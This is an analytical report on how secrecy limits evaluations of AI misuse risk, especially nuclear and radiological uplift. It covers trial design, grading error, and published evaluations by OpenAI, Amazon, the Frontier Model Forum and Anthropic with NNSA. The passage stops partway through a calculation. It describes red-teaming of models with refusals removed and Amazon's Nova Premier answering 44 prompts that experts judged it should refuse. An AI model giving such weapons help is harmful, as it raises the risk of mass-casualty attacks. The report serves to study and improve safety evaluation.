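# How secrecy in a field affects the evaluation of AI misuse risks

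## What a misuse evaluation measures and where secrecy enters

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model would help someone who means to do harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside research groups run their own. The harms include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale fraud, and most are severe and rare. Depending on the results, a developer may release the model as it is, add safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests, or hold it back.

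Evaluators can say a lot about some of these harms but very little about others. A graduate student can test whether a model's code breaks into a practice server, but almost nobody can tell whether its description of a nuclear weapon is correct, and those who can are mostly forbidden to say. Whether secrecy, the obvious explanation, accounts for this difference depends on what the tests measure and at which step a missing fact makes the result less reliable.

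### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest type of evaluation. An evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions and marks the answers against a key, or has an expert mark them with a rubric. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay by the biosecurity group SecureBio, puts the cost of building such a set at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a properly sized human trial. Low scores are the more useful result, because a model that doesn't show the knowledge after a serious effort to draw it out probably cannot teach it. High scores are harder to interpret, since a model that passes a virology exam may not be able to coach someone through laboratory work.

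In red teaming, people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. One success proves that the behaviour is possible but not that it matters, because red-team reports rarely measure what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*). Finding nothing is weak evidence too. It is reassuring only if the testers are better than real attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), testers very probably still miss some.

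A proxy test swaps the harmful task for a safe one that seems to need the same skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives making a pharmaceutical and growing low-risk bacteria as examples. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that the proxy be at least as easy as the harmful task, so that failure at the proxy implies failure at the harmful task. Success at the proxy is much weaker evidence of success at the harmful task. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show statistically that scores on a proxy predict scores on similar tasks before anyone extends the result to a dangerous one. That would be an improvement, but researchers would be checking only safe tasks and would still have to assume that the result extends to the harmful one.

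Trials with human participants compare people who have the model with people who don't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large trial of an unreleased model at Amazon. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in all four CBRN fields. Some had the model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some worked without the model on one day and with it on the next. Experts who did not know which plans had been written with the model's help then scored each plan four to six times. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and came to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met that bar, and after Amazon retrained the model and tightened its filters, the gain no longer appeared in a repeat of the test. Nobody carried out a plan,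 so every score was an expert's forecast of what would have happened.

### Uplift and baseline

The quantity that such a trial estimates is uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model and public tools) − P(success with public tools alone)

The term after the minus sign is the baseline, which is subtracted because a model that only repeats what is available in any library has not made anyone more dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) already makes this argument, counting a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what was attainable without it. Companies have since written the comparison into their rules. Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)".

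The field has not settled on one meaning of "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory uses among leading organisations. OpenAI, for example, has applied the term to changes between versions of a model rather than to changes in what people can do. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference, and the two measures can rank the same results differently. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the chance of success but adds only two percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds twenty. A ratio draws attention to people who could do nothing before (from a baseline of zero it is infinite), but it is unstable when the baseline is tiny, as one would expect it to be in closed fields. A difference tracks the number of extra attempts that would succeed.

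Evaluators also choose what counts as "public tools." Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a traditional search engine, but they report that Meta's framework also includes existing AI models in the baseline. Under Meta's definition, the baseline rises whenever someone releases a good model, so each new model can show little uplift over the last one even as the total help available keeps growing. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot also raise the baseline, which the randomized-trial guidelines list as a threat to the whole comparison.

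### Where openness matters

Openness affects what a language model could have learned about a field, because the model gets that knowledge mainly from text and cannot learn directly from text that never circulated. The cleanest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which found that models trained without documents on dual-use biology scored low on a proxy for biological-threat knowledge but kept their general abilities. The nuclear evidence is much thinner. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) tried ChatGPT on nuclear energy research and asked it about an open-source code for simulating neutrons. The paper expected worse answers about export-controlled codes because less data on them is accessible. That expectation is reasonable, but the paper deliberately did not test it.

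Secrecy also affects how strong the baseline is. People with access to a good public literature can make some progress without any model. For the most capable actors, the baseline may itself be secret. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that the capabilities of states are classified, so an outside evaluator has to guess what a government's weapons scientists could do unaided.

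These two effects change measured uplift in opposite directions. Both the model and the control group learn from an open literature, which raises the first probability in the formula and also the one subtracted from it. Measured uplift may therefore be small in a field with every handbook online, because the control group does well, or in a field whose essential facts are secret, because the model lacks them too. The largest gains are probably somewhere in between, where the facts are public but scattered, technical and hard for a beginner to put together. A small measured uplift is not enough on its own to determine which of these situations applies.

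Someone then has to grade the result. The facts that decide whether an answer or an attempt is correct are the test's ground truth. NIST distinguishes three ways of grading. An answer key works when the question has an agreed answer. An expert with a rubric can judge open-ended work. Sometimes the grader can check the effect directly, such as whether a program ran or a laboratory protocol worked. Secrecy hinders this third method least, because nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. The other two require someone who has the facts and is free to use them.

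### What bad marking does to a trial

An invented example shows how much grading errors can distort measured uplift. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed with public tools and 25% succeed when people also have the model, so the true uplift is 15 percentage points. Suppose also that the graders lack ground truth and mark a share e of attempts incorrectly, with the same error rate for successes and failures in both groups.

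Suppose a share p of attempts truly succeed, and graders misjudge successes and failures at the same rate e. The share they record as successes is then (1 − e)p from real successes plus e(1 − p) from failures, which adds up to e + (1 − 2e)p. Subtracting the control group's figure from the model group's cancels the lone e and leaves (1 − 2e) times the true difference.

| Share mis-marked (e) | Recorded success, public tools | Recorded success, with model | Observed uplift | People needed per group |
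|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 15 points | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 30% | 12 points | about 200 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 35% | 9 points | about 400 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 40% | 6 points | about 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 45% | 3 points | about 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | none | no number is enough |

The last column assumes the usual trial standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With one attempt in five marked wrongly, the trial needs about four times as many people. Most of the increase comes from the smaller difference, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. The rest comes from the extra variation that wrong marks add. At e = 0.5, the marks are no better than random guesses.

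Few trials have that many participants to spare. Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants, but only 35 to 49 in each group in each field. (They scored plans on graded scales, which takes fewer people than pass-or-fail marking, so the table's numbers don't apply directly.) Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should aim for a 95% chance of detection, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. In the invented example, that takes about 160 people per group with perfect marking and about 670 if a fifth of the marks are wrong. The wrong marks also lower the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues favour, from a true value of 2.5 to a recorded 1.35.

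Dividing 9 points by 0.6 corrects for the error on average and gives back the 15, but it does not restore the lost precision. Estimating e also requires someone to check at least a sample of the marks against the real answers, and that check was missing to begin with. Using several graders helps if their mistakes are independent. Gupta and colleagues called in an additional adjudicator whenever two experts' scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. Such a rule catches disagreement but not errors that all the graders share because they relied on the same public sources, which seems the likelier failure in a secret field.

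Grading errors can also inflate the result. The randomized-trial guidelines warn that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency. Suppose a model gives no help, so 10% of attempts truly succeed in both groups, but graders pass one in ten of the model group's failures because they read well. The model group then scores 19% and the control group 10%, so the measured uplift is nine percentage points when the true uplift is zero. Concealing which group had the model from the graders does not prevent this, because they still see the fluent writing.

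Another response is to rely less on statistics. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a good study should aim to describe in detail how the model changes what people do with their tools. That is sensible for small studies. It addresses the shortage of participants but not the shortage of ground truth, because the observer still has to recognise mistakes.

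### Kinds of secrecy

"Secret" covers several largely unrelated conditions. Governments classify information and punish its release. The US Atomic Energy Act goes unusually far. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the Act's category of Restricted Data covers nuclear weapons designs from the moment they are created, even in the hands of an academic. Companies keep commercial secrets, such as industrial processes or the make-up of a model's training data, but can share them under contract if they choose. Other records are confidential by law because they concern particular people. A bank's customer files are one example, and they leave an outside evaluator unable to tell which transactions the bank knows were fraudulent.

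Tacit knowledge differs from the other cases because nobody is hiding it. It is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as how a culture should look or when a reaction is going wrong. Like secrecy, it leaves models little text to learn from, though they have picked up some of it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Unlike secrecy, it doesn't restrict who can mark the work, since an experienced practitioner can do so without clearance, and the result of the experiment often shows whether the work was right.

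All of these are forms of secrecy about the subject. Evaluators may also keep the test itself secret, withholding their questions, pass marks or results even where the field is open. One good reason to do so is that a model can score well from memory if the answers get into its training data, so evaluators keep held-out tests that no developer has seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST has started that runs models on blind data, beginning with systems that handle images and text. The data are hidden because prior exposure would spoil the test, not because they contain weapons secrets.

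The other reason for secrecy is that tests and their results can be dangerous. A question set that closely follows a real route to harm is partly a guide to that route, and SecureBio accepts that the most valid tests may have to stay fully private. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sharing results could spread dangerous capabilities, or show competing developers that they are falling behind and tempt them to cut corners on safety. It suggests, among other things, reporting only that a model has passed some high threshold. When tests or results are withheld, however, outsiders must take the evaluator's word for what was found. SecureBio proposes sharing tests privately with auditors, which it admits is a partial remedy.

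A developer's decision to keep a test hidden is easily confused with government classification of the subject being tested, because both leave the public with a short paragraph and no data. But a developer can publish its hidden test whenever it chooses, while it has no power to declassify a weapon design.

### The claim and its rivals

This report examines the claim that secrecy in a field decides which misuse risks anyone can evaluate. Secrecy gives the model less to learn from, makes the baseline uncertain and leaves graders guessing. NIST lists this problem among its main challenges, noting that information about some risks may be "closely guarded" and that developers may have no access to the expertise they need.

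The same NIST list could also support two rival explanations for why evaluators use proxies. One is that realistic tests can be too dangerous or unethical to run, regardless of who knows the relevant facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers who study weapons assistance risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. On this view, evaluators use proxies because they must not run realistic tests, and they would still need proxies if the public literature were complete.

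NIST also lists physical bottlenecks as a competing factor, noting that controls on materials may do more to determine the real risk than a model's answers do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares fields by how much they depend on physical resources. Cyberattacks happen entirely on computers, and AI training favours skills that are easy to check, so capability in that field quickly leads to harm. Biology needs materials and laboratory work. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, special facilities and usually a state. If a lack of material keeps both probabilities in the formula near zero, uplift is also near zero, and it hardly matters that nobody can grade the model's physics answers.

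The Amazon trial shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. Its nuclear exercise covered acquiring and smuggling material but left out weapon design, as we would expect if the secrecy claim were right. But Gupta and colleagues also regard the theft and smuggling of material as the main nuclear risk (they say so when explaining why participants in that field needed no minimum education), and a trial designed around the physical bottleneck would have looked much the same.

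Novelty is a third alternative to secrecy as an explanation for missing ground truth. If a model proposes something that no one has ever made, the ground truth doesn't exist yet, so a security clearance wouldn't help an evaluator find it. Only an experiment could show whether the proposal works, and that may be an experiment nobody should run.

The explanations make different predictions about evaluators with clearance. If secrecy is the obstacle, they should be able to measure what everyone else cannot. If danger is the obstacle, they should have to rely on proxies like everyone else, and if the task is new, they should have no answers to grade against. Finance offers a fairly clean case of secrecy without danger, since testing a model on old fraud records endangers nobody and needs no rare material, but the records are private.

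## Nuclear weapons tested without classified information

The risk of AI misuse involving nuclear weapons is hard to evaluate because the design facts are secret, nobody can run a realistic test, and the material is scarce. Several companies have still tried to assess the risk using only public information, and their published results give some idea of how much an evaluator can learn without a security clearance. The limits are partly legal, because US law treats nuclear weapons information differently from almost all other secrets.

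### Information that is secret from the start

Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them, but Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is secret automatically. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that anyone who passes on such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, risks fines and prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Act.

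It is unsettled whether any of this applies to AI models. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that gave instructions for building a bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. The law's reach may also depend on whether the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If people can retrieve weapons information from published weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter what the model writes, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

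Intent is the harder part of the argument, since no developer means to injure the country. Zhang and Henderson cite a 1979 case in which the judge more or less assumed "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could do harm. Developers have also warned in public that their models may come to pose nuclear risks, so it would be awkward for them to claim surprise later. But the 1979 ruling binds no other court, and it concerned an article that a person wrote and a magazine chose to print, which is fairly different from a model answering a stranger's question.

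If Zhang and Henderson are right, a red team outside government that got a model to write a correct weapon design could not safely publish the transcript, because it would be Restricted Data. A wrong design would be harmless to publish, but the team would have no way of knowing whether the design was wrong. Asking someone with clearance to check it doesn't help much, because their answers would confirm which details were right. Outsiders can therefore publish a model's failures much more easily than its successes, so the public record will tend to look reassuring whatever the models can do.

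Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. They argue that private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will need a proper process. They also say the Act may override state laws on the same subject, including parts of an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024.

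### What people managed before AI

In the 1960s, long before language models existed, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which it asked a few young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified sources. The laboratory's own experts judged the design credible. The public version of the report is heavily redacted, so outsiders can read the verdict but not most of the reasoning. In today's terms, the experiment was a baseline measurement, because the physicists, like a control group, had only public tools. The graders worked in the weapons programme, so they knew what a working design required.

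In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. These restrictions also stopped the public from finding out how good the design was.

The 1979 case arose when *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a writer who had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. The court, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. Later that year the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and the magazine ran the article.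 No appeals court ever ruled on the doctrine.

These cases are hand-picked, and nobody has counted the people who tried and failed. A paper design is also far from a working weapon. Still, the cases make it hard to believe that the baseline for design knowledge was ever zero, at least for people with some knowledge of physics. The government's argument against Morland is also relevant to language models, since combining scattered public facts is one of the things they do best. A model trained only on unclassified material might still produce information that the law considers secret.

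### OpenAI's tests and the limit it placed on them

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, published at release. OpenAI (2024) described one of the fuller public attempts at a nuclear evaluation in its card for o1, an early reasoning model that is now long out of date. Nine specialists, found by a senior member of the company's national security team, held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse. They judged whether it could help with steps in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon. The final ratings were low risk for 32 conversations and medium for 10. Four had initially been rated high risk, but further experts lowered those ratings.

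OpenAI described a second review only for conversations that a reviewer had already rated high or above. This procedure corrects false alarms but not misses. When nobody may use classified information, misses seem more likely than false alarms, because a reviewer may not recognise that a dull-looking detail matters.

The company also used two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to proliferation. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, and o1 scored 70% on it. That score is hard to interpret because OpenAI discussed no comparison with human experts, as it did for several of its biology tests. It is also less reassuring than a very low score would have been. The case for safety therefore rested mostly on the nine specialists, along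 with the released model's refusal of every prompt that had drawn a medium or high rating.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. It believed that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone make a nuclear or radiological weapon, but repeated that this judgement was limited by what it could test. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

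Two months later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) repeated the caveat almost word for word for a product that searches the web and writes long reports. Such a system could plausibly assemble scattered facts as Morland did, but the only nuclear tests listed were the same two sets of multiple-choice questions, which can't measure that ability. As a further reason for calm, OpenAI added that fissile material and the facilities needed to produce it are expensive, tightly controlled and difficult to hide.

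OpenAI changed its rules in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for measuring a dangerous capability at every major release only if the risk meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and tests must be able to track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing tools must not already be able to cause it, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons met these conditions, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, for which it sets no thresholds.

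OpenAI did not say which condition nuclear capabilities had failed to meet. But it puts a capability on the research list either because nobody can yet measure it rigorously or because it might undermine other safeguards, and only the first reason fits nuclear weapons. OpenAI explained that the basics of weapon design are public, but the knowledge needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified, and there are serious physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. It concluded that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context."

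The company said it would keep testing whether its models refuse high-risk questions about building weapons. Graders don't need classified information for this, because they only have to recognise a request for help with a bomb. But a refusal test doesn't show what the model could tell someone who got past the refusals.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to satisfy Californian and European law, names nuclear weapons again, but only as part of a single risk category covering all four CBRN types. Its lowest tier, for models that add little to what a search engine provides, mentions no particular weapon, and the two tiers above it cover biological and chemical threats. OpenAI gives the same reasons as before and says it will keep developing threat models with national security officials. The rules may change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting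 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, though the reason was that its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### One threshold at Amazon, several kinds of weapon

Amazon has a single threshold for all CBRN weapons. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and that helps materially more than public tools do. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) applied this threshold to the company's most capable model at the time and found the model safe to release.

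The tests behind that finding covered much less than the threshold. Two of the four automated benchmarks concerned hazardous biology and chemistry, and the other two concerned laboratory protocols. The closest any came to nuclear matters was a passing mention of radiochemistry. For the human part, the consultancy Nemesys Insights wrote 120 prompts, all on biology and related delivery systems. Nova Premier answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer, and reviewers rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy on average. Nemesys concluded that the model had a necessary but not sufficient capability for crossing the threshold for biological threats. Nobody reported results for a nuclear or radiological weapon, but Krishna and colleagues still treated the evaluation as covering the whole CBRN threshold.

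The Amazon trial in which 527 people wrote attack plans was a big improvement because it tested all four weapon types. Gupta and colleagues' method, the Threshold Exceedance Framework, breaks the company's threshold into criteria that a study can check separately: who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the study has to cover, and how much improvement counts as material.

The trial's three groups allowed the researchers to measure two kinds of uplift. *Generative* uplift is the gap between plans written with the model from the start and plans written with only a search engine. *Revisionist* uplift is how much people improved their own first-day plans once they had the model. Because no group revised its plans without the model, some of the revisionist gain could come from the extra session of up to four hours. The rule for material uplift guards against this by requiring a gain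 on both measures, but the paper's account of the radiological result mentions only generative uplift.

Gupta and colleagues also asked experts whether the model's instruction reached the level of a good teacher with a PhD, and how likely the model-assisted plans were to work. They compared those estimates with how often real plots had succeeded.

| Weapon type | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery (historical rate) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (historical rate) |
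|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | no | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | no | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear, acquiring and moving material only | no | 26% | 8% (17%) | not assessed |

The chemical row shows why the baseline matters. Experts rated most of the model's chemical instruction as expert-level, but people with a search engine wrote plans that were about as good technically. The last two columns cover only plans written with the model's help, so a high figure there is not evidence of uplift.

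The nuclear row covers a different task from the other three. Participants in the other fields planned the making and use of a weapon. In the nuclear exercise, they played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain fissile material and move it across a border. The plan ended there, before the production and deployment of a weapon that Amazon's threshold concerns. "No material uplift" is a fair summary of the result, but it can't show that the model falls below the nuclear part of the threshold.

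Because the test left out weapon design, graders didn't need to know design secrets. The 11 technical experts who graded the nuclear plans were largely the same people who graded the radiological ones, and decades of work in a reactor setting was enough to qualify. The instructions told graders to score the plans without supplying missing details or saying which steps were wrong. This is a sensible way to use experts' knowledge without writing it down, and it could be useful in other secret fields, but it also means that nobody can check a grader's reasoning later.

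Secrecy also limits the smuggling benchmark. The historical rate of 17% comes from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material, and the authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. The database is not public, and it cannot include thefts that nobody noticed. Four successes out of 23 are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 39%. The experts' estimate of 8% is within that range, so the finding that the model-assisted plans fell below the historical rate is weak.

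### Turning to the security of nuclear sites

The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, also avoided weapon design. During 2025 it ran workshops with nuclear specialists and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The experts said at the outset that progress was hard without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the group therefore focused on a stage before weapon-building, the security of civilian nuclear material and sites. It judged theft of material and sabotage of a facility to be the gravest outcomes.

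This only partly solved the problem. Later in the same document, the Frontier Model Forum reports that much of the important information about site security, weak points and likely threats is also sensitive or classified. Without it, developers struggle to map routes to harm, design tests or decide what level of capability would be worrying. This secrecy protects the details of particular buildings and procedures rather than the physics of a weapon, but it makes grading almost as hard for outsiders. They can ask a model to find a nuclear site's weaknesses, but only the operator and the regulator know whether it has found real ones.

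The experts again worried most that a model could combine public facts. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public, and that was safer when people had to request documents and read them themselves. A model can collect and compare them in minutes. The Frontier Model Forum published no test of whether current models do this well enough to matter. It lists evaluations that need no classified information as possible future work.

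### Which weapons the company frameworks cover

The big developers disagree on whether nuclear weapons need a threshold. Amazon's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and so does Google DeepMind's, according to a comparison of company frameworks by Gupta and colleagues. OpenAI has specific thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons and treats nuclear weapons separately, citing classification and physical barriers. Anthropic's two current weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons, and the company has worked with government specialists on nuclear questions. According to the same comparison, NIST's draft guide names all four types in its main text, but its detailed appendix covers only chemical and biological weapons.

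The Nova Premier evaluation showed that having a threshold doesn't guarantee a test. Dropping the threshold also doesn't mean that a company considers the danger small. OpenAI said it would prioritize nuclear risks in its research because it judged them likely to be much more severe than radiological ones.

OpenAI's reasoning is weakest for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material or expose people to it without a nuclear explosion. They need no fissile material or classified bomb design, so the company's published reasons hardly apply to them, but it moved them off the tracked list together with nuclear weapons. They are also the one type for which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift. OpenAI's definition of severe harm may provide a better reason for the decision. Of 42 past radiological plots in the database that Gupta and colleagues used, none caused as many as 100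 casualties, far below the thousands that OpenAI requires. But the company's legal framework uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which a radiological attack could plausibly reach.

### Material as the main barrier

Companies may test so little in this field because they don't expect to find much. The Frontier Model Forum says the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge. It suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than testing models.

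Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this argument is and what it leaves out. Let m be the chance that a group gets the material, and k the chance that it can turn the material into a working weapon. Its chance of success is m × k. If a model raises k to k′ and leaves m alone, then

uplift = m × (k′ − k)

Scarce material makes the measured uplift tiny, but it doesn't by itself make the risk negligible. Suppose, for illustration, that m is one in a thousand and that a model raises k from 10% to 50%. The uplift is 0.04 percentage points, too small for any trial to detect, yet the group is five times as likely to succeed. If the weapon would kill 100,000 people, the model has added 40 expected deaths per attempt, compared with 15 for an uplift of 15 percentage points in an attack that would kill 100 people.

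The formula also assumes that the model doesn't help anyone get the material. Gupta and colleagues tested roughly this assumption and found no material uplift, which supports the idea that material is the barrier. Their experts' estimates fit that idea less well. On average, technical experts gave the model-assisted plans about an 8% chance of delivering the material, and operational experts gave them 14%. If one amateur in twelve could buy and smuggle enough for a bomb on $75,000, material would not be much of a barrier. More likely, people are bad at estimating the chances of rare events, and these estimates are too high. That would also make them poor evidence that material is the barrier.

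The argument is strongest for a lone attacker or a small group. A government that already has enriched uranium or plutonium is past that barrier, but its engineers may still lack design knowledge. The company tests described here focus on novices, partly because the safety frameworks do, so they provide little evidence about such governments.

Companies' publications suggest that the scarcity of nuclear material and secrecy both matter, in different ways. Scarcity is a good reason to put biology first, and OpenAI's system cards say that chemical and biological threats have the lowest barriers to entry. But scarcity does not explain why OpenAI called its conclusion about o1 limited or why it wanted the Department of Energy involved. If OpenAI had been confident that scarcity settled the question, it would not have needed to add that caveat or seek the department's involvement.

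## Nuclear weapons tested by government specialists

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got the kind of government help that OpenAI said a full nuclear evaluation would need. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA's specialists know what a working weapon requires and are cleared to use that knowledge when they grade an answer. If secrecy is the obstacle for other evaluators, these specialists should be able to measure what OpenAI and Amazon could not. They may well have done so, but the partners published figures only for a filter they built together, not for how much Claude could help someone make a weapon.

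### From a secure server to a list of warning signs

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that NNSA had been testing Claude since April. Anthropic later said its formal partnership with NNSA began in February, so testing may have started two months after the agreement. NNSA staff first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ways someone could use it to develop a weapon. They then moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed that nobody had put a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before.

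The secure setting matters because a specialist's questions can reveal as much as the model's answers. Someone who knows how a weapon works asks pointed questions and follows up on correct answers, so a careful reader could learn something from the transcript even if the model knew very little. A correct design detail might also be Restricted Data as soon as Claude produced it. On a Top Secret system, testers can ask what they like and compare the answers with classified facts.

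Anthropic learns little about its own model from NNSA's tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. When Amazon's trial found a problem with radiological plans, Amazon could study the results, retrain the model and repeat the test. Anthropic, by contrast, has to work from whatever guidance NNSA can give without revealing the reasons for it.

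The most useful advice was a list of risk indicators. Anthropic reported that, after a year of red teaming, NNSA drew up the list to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. The staff then used it to build a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

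Such a list lets the company act on the specialists' judgement without learning the facts behind it, but it probably can't include every sign they would look for. Suppose that interest in some dull-looking detail is a sure sign of a serious weapons project, because only people who are quite far along need to know it. If the detail were listed, every reader would learn that it matters. NNSA may therefore have had to leave out the most useful signs, or describe them so broadly that they also match students' homework questions.

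### Checking the filter without exchanging secrets

Anthropic and NNSA then tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which are invented for the test, because NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic generated hundreds of concerning and harmless prompts from examples NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier, and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300 prompts.

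| Step | What NNSA saw | What Anthropic saw | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Claude's answers, and classified facts to grade them against | high-level metrics and guidance | that the testing took place, and on which early models |
| Risk indicators | the list and the reasons for it | the list | the purpose of the list |
| Synthetic test | example prompts and the classifier's results | all the prompts and results | overall accuracy |
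| Use on real conversations | nothing that Anthropic has described | the flagged conversations | a few anecdotes |

The exchange was possible because checking labels required an easier judgment than red teaming did. NNSA only had to decide whether a prompt was worrying. It didn't have to tell Anthropic whether an answer about a weapon was correct, which would have confirmed a secret.

The test was not fully independent of the classifier's development, because NNSA's list shaped the classifier, NNSA's examples shaped the test, and Anthropic revised the classifier after seeing how it did. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes the company as using synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Unless the final figures came from fresh prompts, which Anthropic did not report, they probably overstate the classifier's performance somewhat. The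 test Anthropic described also could not show whether the classifier misses signs too sensitive to share, because it used only material that both sides could see. NNSA could check that by running the classifier on its own classified prompts inside a secure system.

### What the accuracy figures imply

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

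These percentages are enough to work out the mix of prompts. Every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier passed as harmless. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.052 × c = 0.038, so c ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were concerning, though the published figures are rounded, so the share could be anywhere from 71% to 75%. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were concerning and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

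The overall accuracy of 96% depends on this mix, which is very different from real traffic. A filter that passed everything as harmless would have scored 27% on the test. If only one real conversation in 10,000 were concerning, the same filter would be right 99.99% of the time without detecting any of the concerning ones. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are more informative because neither depends directly on the mix of prompts.

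The rate of zero false positives sounds like the best of the results, but it rests on only 80 or so prompts. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless conversations, the chance that it flags none of 80 is (1 − f)^80. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3.7%, so by the usual standard the test rules out only rates above about 4%. Lower rates can still do a lot of damage when the thing being looked for is rare. Imagine 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, ten of them concerning, and a classifier that catches 94.8% of those ten on average:

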